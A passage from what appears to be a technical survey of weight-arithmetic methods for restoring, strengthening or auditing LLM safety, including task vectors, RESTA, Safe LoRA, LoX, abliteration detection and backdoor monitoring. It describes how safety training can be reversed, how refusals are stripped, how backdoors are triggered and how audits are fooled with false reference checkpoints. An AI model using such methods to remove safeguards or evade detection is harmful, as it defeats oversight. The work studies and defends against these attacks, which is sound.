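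All of these methods need scores for text as the program generates it, so a developer can't supply the scores in a fixed file, as it could for Diff Mining. It would have to release the reference's weights or run an interface that returns scores at every step. That access can also be used for harm. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues showed with "emulated disalignment" that subtracting in the opposite direction can reverse a model's safety training. Reichherzer and colleagues respond that anyone able to do this already has the less safe of the two models.

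## Adding and subtracting weights to change safety behaviour

Proxy tuning has to run extra models for every token it generates. Someone who has the models' weights can make a similar change once, by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's and adding the difference to a third. The result is an ordinary model file. Researchers use such edits to restore refusals, filter fine-tuning updates and make safety training harder to undo. Most of these methods do not need the pretrained base.

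### Task vectors

The basic technique comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a model on some task and subtract the weights it started with. The difference is a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start.

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The edited model is θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the edit and θ can come from the starting model or a related one.

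In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the first controls how readily it refuses and the second its coding skill. The weights start at (1.0, 1.0), and refusal training moves them to (1.6, 1.1), so the task vector is the difference, (0.6, 0.1).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at half strength | (1.0, 1.0) + 0.5 · (0.6, 0.1) | (1.3, 1.05), refuses somewhat more |
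| Negation | (1.0, 1.0) − (0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.9), refuses less than at the start |
| Transfer to a coding model that lost some refusals | (0.7, 2.0) + (0.6, 0.1) | (1.3, 2.1), refuses again and still codes well |

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation by training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Training on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%. They also tested addition on image classifiers. Adding two task vectors to one model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialist models, and adding eight kept 91.2%, so the vectors interfere with one another a little.

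### Why the models need a common ancestor

Two networks can behave identically with different weights. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both double the input. The difference between them, (1, −1), reflects no difference in behaviour, but adding it to the first network's weights gives (3, 0), which turns every input into zero.

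In models trained separately from scratch, the same weight can play different roles. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less, so each weight keeps roughly the role it had in the parent. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that when models come from one pretrained checkpoint, adding two task vectors produces internal features close to the sum of those that each vector produces alone. But a shared checkpoint is not always enough for task vectors to combine well. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) identify the crucial condition as "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that each vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task.

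### Restoring refusals with a safety vector

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treat the loss as an unwanted step of unknown size λ against a "safety vector", and try to reverse it. Their method, RESTA, calculates

θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + γ · (θ_aligned − θ_unaligned).

If γ equals λ, the unwanted step cancels exactly. Nobody knows λ in advance, so γ has to come from trial and error.

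To get θ_unaligned, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat to answer 100 harmful questions. The copy stayed useful but stopped refusing, so its difference from the chat model mostly reflects safety. Subtracting the pretrained base instead would mix harmlessness with helpfulness, because alignment training usually teaches them together. RESTA therefore needs the fine-tuned model's immediate parent and an unaligned copy of that parent, which anyone with the parent's weights can make.

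The chat model was fine-tuned separately on Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, code and mathematics, which produced five models. The safety vector was then added to each with γ at 0.5. The harmful-answer rates below are averages over the five models on 550 harmful questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
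| Harmful answers, LoRA | 2.18% | 33.57% | 13.22% |
| Harmful answers, full fine-tuning | 2.18% | 22.16% | 4.68% |
| Coding score, LoRA | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 |
| Coding score, full fine-tuning | 11.59 | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| Mathematics score, LoRA | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 |
| Mathematics score, full fine-tuning | 22.74 | 31.39 | 31.84 |

The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, so results on that set overstate the method's effect. On a separate set covering different topics, the LoRA models' rate still fell from 18.21% to 5.85%.

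Later tests are less favourable. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) found RESTA much less effective on badly compromised models. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on a Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. These included a plain task vector, derived by giving an aligned model extra safety training, and SafeMERGE, which blends in a safer model's weights only at layers where fine-tuning has moved away from a safety-related subspace.

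| | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Plain task vector, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

RESTA barely helped on one set of harmful requests and made the model worse on the other. The strength of the task vector also matters a great deal. In a separate run, Seth and colleagues applied the plain task vector at full strength, and both refusals (13.5%) and medical accuracy (20.7%) fell sharply.

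The amount of damage also affects how well a repair works. In a wider comparison, Seth and colleagues averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics lowered its rate only from 80.3% to 77.5%, and a task vector raised it to 96.7%. Training Llama 3.2 3B on code lowered its rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and a task vector raised it to 68.0%. Unlearning, which trains the damaged model against harmful answers, reached 99.1%. These figures come from single runs, and a rate well above the original may partly reflect needless refusals.

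A general safety vector may also fail to reduce harms specific to a model's task. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, after which it cited traits such as sex or religion in 95.8% of its answers to adversarial questions about fair lending, up from 66.7%. Repairing the weights raised refusals of ordinary harmful requests above their original level but lowered the share of biased answers only to 91.7%.

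### Filtering an update with Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA edits the fine-tuning update instead of adding a correction to it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start by calculating an alignment matrix for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

They then project the LoRA update ΔW onto the subspace that V spans:

ΔW_projected = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ · ΔW.

If alignment moved the weights along (1, 1) and fine-tuning moved them by (3, −1), the projection of the fine-tuning update is (1, 1). The method measures the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates, here 0.45, and replaces the original update with the projected one only in layers where the similarity is below a chosen threshold. Hsu and colleagues mostly use the faster approximation VVᵀ/‖V‖ · ΔW, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.

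By default, the two checkpoints are a developer's chat model and its pretrained base. The results below show the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse and a usefulness score. The summarization data included 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
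|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, summarization | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, summarization | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37% | 49.04% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, harmless instructions | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 of 10 | 5.62 of 10 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 harmful examples only | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 of 10 | 6.34 of 10 |

The last row is probably the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that test, and the model's scores returned almost exactly to those of the original chat model (3.03% and 6.31). That would also happen if the projection had removed most of the fine-tuning. The summarization tests are better evidence, because the Llama 2 model kept nearly all of its new skill after the method changed only seven layers.

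Another reason for caution is that a projection keeps movement along a line in either direction. If fine-tuning exactly reversed the alignment update V, its update would be −V, and the exact projection would leave it unchanged.

The default recipe uses the pretrained base, but Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results with a copy of the chat model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. *SafeMERGE* (2025) likewise reports that most of the projections for Qwen 2 stayed identical when a safety-tuned model replaced the base as one of the references. A newer variant, *CSULoRA* (2026), takes its subspace from the pre-alignment base and the aligned model. It weakens the parts of an update that lie outside the subspace instead of discarding them, to preserve more of what the user wanted to teach the model.

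### Strengthening alignment before release with LoX

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, try to prevent the damage. Their method pushes a model further in the direction that alignment training has already moved it, so that later fine-tuning has more to undo. For each weight matrix,

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW), where ΔW = W_aligned − W_base.

Singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into directions ranked by size, and Proj_k keeps only the k largest. Perin and colleagues choose the smallest k for which adding those directions to the base model makes it refuse about as reliably as the aligned model. For their main model, k was only six.

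In the two-weight example, suppose the model refuses harmful requests as long as its first weight is above 1.2. Alignment raised that weight from 1.0 to 1.6. A later fine-tune that subtracts 0.6 would break the refusals. With α at 1.25, LoX raises the weight by another 0.75 to 2.35 before that fine-tune, which then leaves it at 1.75, so the model still refuses.

In the experiments, the pretrained Llama 2 7B was aligned with DPO on 65,600 preference pairs, modified using LoX with α = 1.25, and then fine-tuned. Harmful compliance was zero before the fine-tuning.

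| Later fine-tuning | Harmful compliance without LoX | With LoX | Usefulness without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% | 37.07% | 36.47% |
| Dolly, harmless instructions | 52% | 7% | 2.07 | 2.23 |
| Alpaca, harmless instructions | 32% | 9% | – | – |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% | – | – |
| Examples that teach unconditional obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% | – | – |

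The protection weakens as fine-tuning gets stronger. When Perin and colleagues trained longer on Dolly and picked the most helpful version of each model, harmful compliance was 33% with LoX and 60% without. On a model aligned with only 22,500 pairs, LoX raised harmful compliance under the obedience attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. For Mistral 7B, LoX hardly changed the result of training on Alpaca (69% to 66%), and α had to stay at 0.5 because larger values produced nonsense. Extending all the directions instead of the top few also broke models sooner.

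LoX needs the checkpoint from before alignment training, which here was the pretrained base. The developer always has that checkpoint and can use LoX before a release, but withholding it from the public stops outsiders from strengthening the released model in the same way. They could substitute a copy of the released model trained to comply with harmful requests, but the directions would then reflect how that copy lost its refusals, which may differ from how the developer trained them in.

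### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger proposed a method in 2025 that avoids the earlier checkpoint by design. It trains two copies of the same model in opposite directions, for example one to refuse harmful requests and one to comply, and adds the difference to the model:

θ_new = θ + α · (θ_refuse − θ_comply).

Subtracting the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's gives the difference between their two task vectors, because the starting weights cancel, as does anything both copies learned. Suppose the starting model is at (1.0, 1.0), where the first number represents refusal and the second coding skill. The refusing copy ends at (1.5, 1.3) and the complying copy at (0.7, 1.3). The contrastive difference is (0.8, 0), which affects only refusals. RESTA would subtract the complying copy from the starting model and get (0.3, −0.3), which also reduces coding skill.

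Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested contrastive steering on six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, editing only one type of weight matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised refusals of requests about crime from 42.2% to 86.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 15.4%. Their own version edits only the parts of those matrices that appear to cause refusals, which make up less than 5% of the model's weights. With this version, the model refused 83.6% of requests about crime and only 2.6% of harmless ones. For sexual content, however, the two versions led to almost equal refusal rates, and the narrower edit caused more needless refusals (7.2% against 3.8%).

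RESTA's results aren't directly comparable with those of Kasliwal and colleagues, because RESTA repaired refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, while they raised refusals above the released model's level. RESTA's usefulness tests also measured coding, mathematics and similar skills, so they would not have revealed needless refusals of harmless requests.

### Does safety have its own direction?

All these methods assume that safety training moves the weights in directions that other training mostly doesn't. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly perpendicular, which would explain why adding them causes little interference. However, vectors for similar tasks overlapped more, and refusing well has a lot in common with following instructions well.

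Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the main directions of the base-to-aligned weight difference are specific to safety. They fine-tuned five aligned Llama and Qwen models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update along those directions. This preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping an equally large part along random directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

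Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, with a smaller loss of mathematical skill. They conclude that any training has a large effect in the alignment directions. Restricting updates to these directions controls how much a model changes, but not whether the change is harmful. This fits the suspicion that Safe LoRA works partly by shrinking the update.

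*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes a model's weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the main directions of its existing weights. Similarities were typically below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Whether safety can be separated from the rest of the model may therefore depend on how the developer trained it. But the paper compared safety updates with the original weights, not with updates from other fine-tuning, so it doesn't refute Ponkshe and colleagues' result.

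The side effects of steering also suggest that no single, isolated part of the model controls refusals. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the weights that seemed least relevant to refusing, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for requests about crime still rose from 42.2% to 65.0%. Editing the model to refuse requests about crime also made it refuse far more requests about other subjects. The edit for sexual content lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%.

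### Working from the post-trained weights alone

Someone with only a released chat model can still make a safety vector for it by training a copy to comply with harmful requests. This vector is enough for RESTA and, judging by the experiment on Llama 2, for Safe LoRA. *LSSF* (2026) takes the same approach but keeps only the strongest directions of the safety vector. The disadvantage is that the user has to create an unsafe model.

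If even the chat model is missing and only a damaged fine-tune of it remains, contrastive steering can start from the damaged model, but ordinary retraining may be simpler. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples were enough to undo the effect of fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, bringing harmful compliance down to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), however, found that retraining only partly repaired misaligned models, often made them slightly less useful, and could make models with strong safeguards less safe.

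None of these options recovers the difference between the developer's base and aligned weights. Without that difference, an outsider can change how readily the model refuses, but can't extend or reverse the specific changes that the developer's alignment training made.

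## Inspecting weight differences to detect tampering and harmful training

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's can also show how somebody else has changed a model. A platform that hosts open models might want to know whether an uploaded checkpoint's weights have been edited to remove refusals, a change known as abliteration. Abliterated copies appear within days of a major release.

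### Two signals of removed refusals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compares the uploaded model, called the candidate, with a trusted reference, ideally the released chat model that the candidate came from. The audit combines two signals.

One signal is how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests. The auditor runs 500 pairs of prompts through the reference, each pair starting with the same verb, and averages the activations separately for the harmful and harmless prompts. In a model that refuses, the two averages lie well apart in the middle layers. The direction from one to the other is the refusal direction. The auditor then measures how far apart the averages lie along that direction in each model:

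ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the reference.

If the gap is 10 units in the reference and 1 unit in the candidate, ρ is 0.1. An intact model has a ρ near 1.

The other signal is the share of the weight difference that a single direction captures. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of the directions that singular value decomposition finds, from largest to smallest, the share is

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

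averaged over two matrices in each middle layer. Removing refusals tends to change each matrix in very few directions, which gives a high share. In most of the harmless models that Hurtado tested, no single direction captured half of the change.

For example, suppose an edit changes a 2-by-2 matrix by the amounts in the first row of this table:

| Rows of the weight difference | Singular values | E₁ |
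|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 4 and 0 | 16/16 = 1.0 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | √5 and √5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The first matrix turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and turns (1, −1) into zero. Its singular values are 4 and 0, so one direction captures the whole change. The second matrix also makes (1, 1) four times as long, but it doubles (1, −1). The third stretches every vector equally, which gives the lowest share possible for a matrix this small. In a real matrix with thousands of directions, an evenly spread change would have a share close to zero.

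Each signal partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. The gap ratio is specific to refusal but measures only one direction, so it misses some edits that remove refusals in several directions at once. It also works poorly on reasoning models, where refusal may be determined only after the model starts reasoning about a request. The weight share catches many of these cases, but it can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. When Hurtado restored refusals to an altered model, the share was still 1.0. The audit therefore expresses both signals in standard deviations and adds them, reversing the sign of ρ so that a higher total is more suspicious.

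### Results on public checkpoints

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 altered checkpoints and 37 benign ones, which were ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. The checkpoints came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, for which guessing would score 0.5. It also gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered models caught and the share of benign models passed, on model families not used to set the threshold.

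| Signal | AUROC | Balanced accuracy on unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Gap ratio alone | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Weight share alone | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On unseen families, the combined audit caught 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the benign ones. At those rates, if one upload in 100 had lost its refusals, only about one flag in 13 would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged models manually rather than rejecting them automatically. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because the benign set contained no models trained to refuse more.

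A platform could instead send harmful requests to each uploaded model and see whether it answers them. Hurtado identified the altered models in much the same way, with another language model judging the answers. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the audit catches altered models that this kind of test would miss.

### WeightWatch

The weight signal comes from WeightWatch, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, designed for a different job. WeightWatch monitors a fine-tuned model in use and flags individual inputs that set off something unusual it learned in fine-tuning:

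1. Subtract the reference's weights from the fine-tuned model's in two matrices per layer, and keep the 20 largest directions from each.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer with use. An ordinary input is no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest or lowest value along a direction, so after n inputs, the chance that the next ordinary input causes a false alarm is at most about 2/n for each direction. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the chance across all directions is at most 4%.

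Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored model that answered harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations for eight of them. It flagged only 67% for the ninth, probably because that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations. For all nine, it flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Results varied more on three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or suppress harmful content, where it flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about the affected material.

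They also used the method to examine developers' own post-training, which requires the pretrained base model. They ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Emoji featured in 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

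This is more than the activation difference lens found when comparing chat models with their bases, but it is still incomplete. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet none of the directions reflected it. The method also can't reveal a backdoor in this kind of audit unless some of the conversations contain the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the backdoor test using the directions of the fine-tuned weights alone to find out how much the reference contributes. The five models had learned their backdoors during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

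| Model | Triggered prompts flagged, with reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

False alarms rose from under 2% to about 10%, so for models 1 and 4 the version without a reference was no better than guessing. It worked perfectly on two of the others, but an auditor would not know in advance which kind of model they were inspecting.

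Even when the base model is available, an unusual weight difference doesn't prove tampering. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents' tool use, found that poisoned models' weights had moved 1.25 to 1.95 times as far from the base as those of harmless models after almost the same number of training steps. But a platform rarely has a harmless model from a matching training run for comparison. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that harmless adaptation can produce weight anomalies too, so its scanner needs other evidence before giving its most serious verdict.

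### Wrong and false references

A platform may not know which checkpoint an upload came from. Hurtado tested the effect of using the wrong one by comparing an altered Qwen3 chat model with its pretrained base instead of its true parent, the released chat model. The weight share fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the edit.

The matrix example shows why the share falls when the altered model is compared with the pretrained base. Suppose ordinary chat training had changed the matrix by (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the later edit changed it by (2, 2) and (2, 2). The difference from the chat model contains only the edit, so the share is 1.0. The difference from the pretrained base contains both changes, which add up to (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the share is 0.8. More extensive post-training would probably lower the share further. The 0.77 comes from a single altered model.

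The pretrained base can thus replace a missing chat model in at least some cases. Withholding the base doesn't affect this audit, because the chat model is the better reference.

Lying about the reference model is much more damaging. If the uploader names a model that had already lost its refusals as the original, the two models differ little in either signal. Hurtado tried two such cases, and the altered model passed in both. At the extreme, comparing a checkpoint with itself gives a weight difference of zero and a ρ of exactly 1. False references are a practical concern because uploaders to Hugging Face fill in the "base_model" field themselves.

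Hurtado therefore argues that platforms should reject references supplied by uploaders and rely on originals signed by the publisher. The publisher would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a private key. The platform could then confirm that its reference is the file the publisher released. Another option is a hardware-backed record of how a checkpoint was trained. Hurtado also suggests checking the reference for missing refusals, but did not test this.

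A developer could also sign the hash of a base model that it keeps private. An auditor who later gained access to the weights could then confirm that they matched the signed hash, though outsiders still couldn't run any weight comparison.

Even when auditors have the genuine base model for comparison, a model's owner can train it to evade the detector, so the audit is useful as a first filter but can't guarantee that the model is intact.

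### Scoring harmful fine-tuning with TRACE

A model can also become harmful through fine-tuning on data that contains some harmful answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for this in the difference between two models' activations, using a sparse autoencoder to filter out changes in style. In the main test, on a model with half a billion parameters, it separated clean from contaminated fine-tunes perfectly, even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. The method requires a trusted reference model, and Parekh notes that it therefore can't be used when the clean original is unknown or disputed.

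TRACE needs only model weights. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune three groups of copies of a trusted parent model. The first group learns to comply with harmful requests, the second to refuse them, and the third to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and code. TRACE averages the first group's task vectors to get a harmful prototype, and averages those of the other two groups, counting each group equally, to get a non-harmful one.

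To score an unknown fine-tune, TRACE finds the combination of the two prototypes that best matches its weight difference, with no negative amounts of either. The score is the harmful prototype's share of that combination. For example, if the harmful prototype is (4, 1), the non-harmful one is (1, 3), and the unknown difference is (6, 7), then one harmful prototype plus two non-harmful ones is an exact match. The score is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. The score should rise with the percentage of harmful training examples, but it isn't an estimate of that percentage.

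Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on 760 fine-tunes of four released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful examples was at least 0.986 for every model (1 is a perfect ordering). They also trained matched pairs of models on identical prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The compliant models scored higher, so TRACE was responding to what the models had learned to do, not just to harmful subject matter.

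The next table shows AUROC at low levels of contamination. All columns except the third compare contaminated models with models trained only on harmless data.

| Harmful examples | TRACE | TRACE, against matched refusal training | CANARY, rebuilt | WeightWatch, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.548 | 0.471 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.573 | 0.481 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.650 | 0.484 |
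| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 0.534 |

The comparison between methods is less reliable than TRACE's own results. Bao and colleagues had no official code for CANARY, so they rebuilt the method from its description. They also applied WeightWatch to different matrices and removed its monitoring of live inputs, the task it was designed for.

These training sets had only 100 examples, but the result held in a more realistic test. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 10,000 examples from a varied instruction dataset, with up to 10% harmful answers. With the prototypes unchanged, the rank correlations were 0.979 and 0.992.

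TRACE recognizes only the kinds of training that its prototypes represent. On models with a trigger-activated backdoor, its average AUROC was 0.232, much worse than guessing. Adding a prototype made from 24 backdoored models per parent raised this to 0.721, but an auditor would have to know what kind of backdoor to expect.

TRACE needs the parent's weights and enough computing power to train the copies, some of them deliberately harmful. A full set has 16 copies per group, though four to eight worked nearly as well. Checking a developer's own post-training would require copies trained from the pretrained base. Bao and colleagues have not tested TRACE on reinforcement learning or multi-stage training.

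### Approximating the training data

The weight difference can also help an outsider find data whose effect is similar to that of the model's training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that searches a large collection of public text for a substitute training set.

For a classification task, SELECT has the fine-tuned model label every text in the collection. It then calculates each text's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. It adds texts one at a time to build a set whose combined push points from the starting weights towards the final ones. This avoids the near-duplicates that Morris and colleagues got when they took the texts with the best individual matches. To save computing power, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradients.

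Morris and colleagues judged the selected texts by training a new model on them. In these tests, SELECT chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000. The last column gives the result of training on the real data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news stories into four topics, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
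| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web documents, Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Predicting web documents, Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The weight difference clearly helps in the classification tasks. But for Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the lowest-perplexity texts did almost as well as SELECT (2.63).

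A good substitute also isn't necessarily similar to the original data. On the web documents, a measure of the distance in meaning between the chosen and real data was 1.329 for SELECT, barely lower than the 1.331 for random texts. An auditor could therefore use the selected texts as a clue to what the training taught, but not as evidence that the developer used them. The results also depend on the pool, with accuracy on the news task at 79.2% using Wikipedia passages and 36.3% using film reviews. SELECT does better when the pool contains some of the real training data, so it might help to check a suspicion that the developer used a particular public dataset.

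SELECT needs the full weights from before and after training. Morris and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, although SELECT still beat random selection when they used the wrong one. They cite Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as models whose developers published both checkpoints but not the training data. Their experiments used one short round of fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how well SELECT would work on a developer's full post-training. An outsider could test that only with the pretrained base.

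## Which open-weight developers publish base models, and their reasons

To examine a developer's post-training, outsiders usually need the pretrained base model it started from. The table lists major open-weight releases, meaning models whose finished weights anyone can download, and shows whether the developer also published the base model. Most entries come from the developers' own pages, and several others come from the European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open each model is, as it stood in August 2026. A name such as 30B-A3B means that the model has 30 billion parameters in total and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

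| Release | Date | Base published? | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Yes | Includes the 27B |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Yes | Includes Maverick, the larger model |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Some sizes | Six of eight; not the 32B or 235B-A22B |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Yes | Released in one size |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | Yes | |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No | |
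| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | No | |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | Yes | Intermediate checkpoints too |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | Built on the published DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Released in one size |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | Unclear | The index names GLM-5 as its own base |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | Unclear | The index names an older model, with a question mark |
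| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February–March 2026 | Some sizes | Includes the 9B and 35B-A3B; not the 27B |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | April 2026 | No | |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Every size | Flash and Pro |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | No | |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | August 2026 | No | |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 2026 | None mentioned | Two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small |

### Two developers that stopped

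Alibaba's practice has changed the most. For Qwen3, it withheld only the bases of the largest dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the largest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. For Qwen3.5, it published bases for the four smallest sizes, as Product Hunt noted at the time, and for the 35B-A3B, but again withheld the largest dense one. The Qwen3.6 collection contains two models, each in standard and compressed form, and no base. On Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B, a user posted a request titled "Base model, PLEASE!!!" Another suggested starting from the Qwen3.5-27B base, then found that Alibaba had never released it.

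Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, included a base model in its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection but not in its next major release, Kimi K3. Shortly before K3 launched on 27 July 2026, Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page listed one planned item, Kimi-K3. The model card, *Kimi K3*, describes only a post-trained model that always reasons before it answers.

Other developers have not followed. DeepSeek published base models for both sizes of V4, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Microsoft had already withheld base models in April 2024, when it released only instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3. The table therefore shows two prominent developers stopping, not an industry-wide trend. Even so, Alibaba's change could affect safety research more than most, because many of the studies in earlier sections used Qwen models.

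A developer can withhold base models while becoming more open in other ways. With version 3.8, Qwen released the weights of a model in its top "Max" class for the first time. Meta became less open, launching Muse Spark in April 2026 without any weights, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

A published base can also be hard to compare with its post-trained version. DeepSeek distributes V4's base models mainly in 8-bit precision, but part of the post-trained models in 4-bit. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would therefore mix rounding differences with the effects of post-training, which could be a problem for methods that look for small changes.

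### What the label "Base" covers

A published checkpoint called "Base" may still have an unclear training history. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" on its model card, but further down lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The same line appears on the card for Qwen3.8-27B, a finished chat model, so it may just be template text. Even so, Qwen presumably had to show the base model some text in chat format to train its chat tokens.

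One user, who wanted to build a complete post-training process on this checkpoint, asked Qwen whether it had used instructions, assistant answers, tool use or worked reasoning at any stage, including mid-training. The user accepted that more training on raw code, papers or web pages still counts as pretraining. A general answer without details of the data would have been enough. The discussion contains no reply from Qwen.

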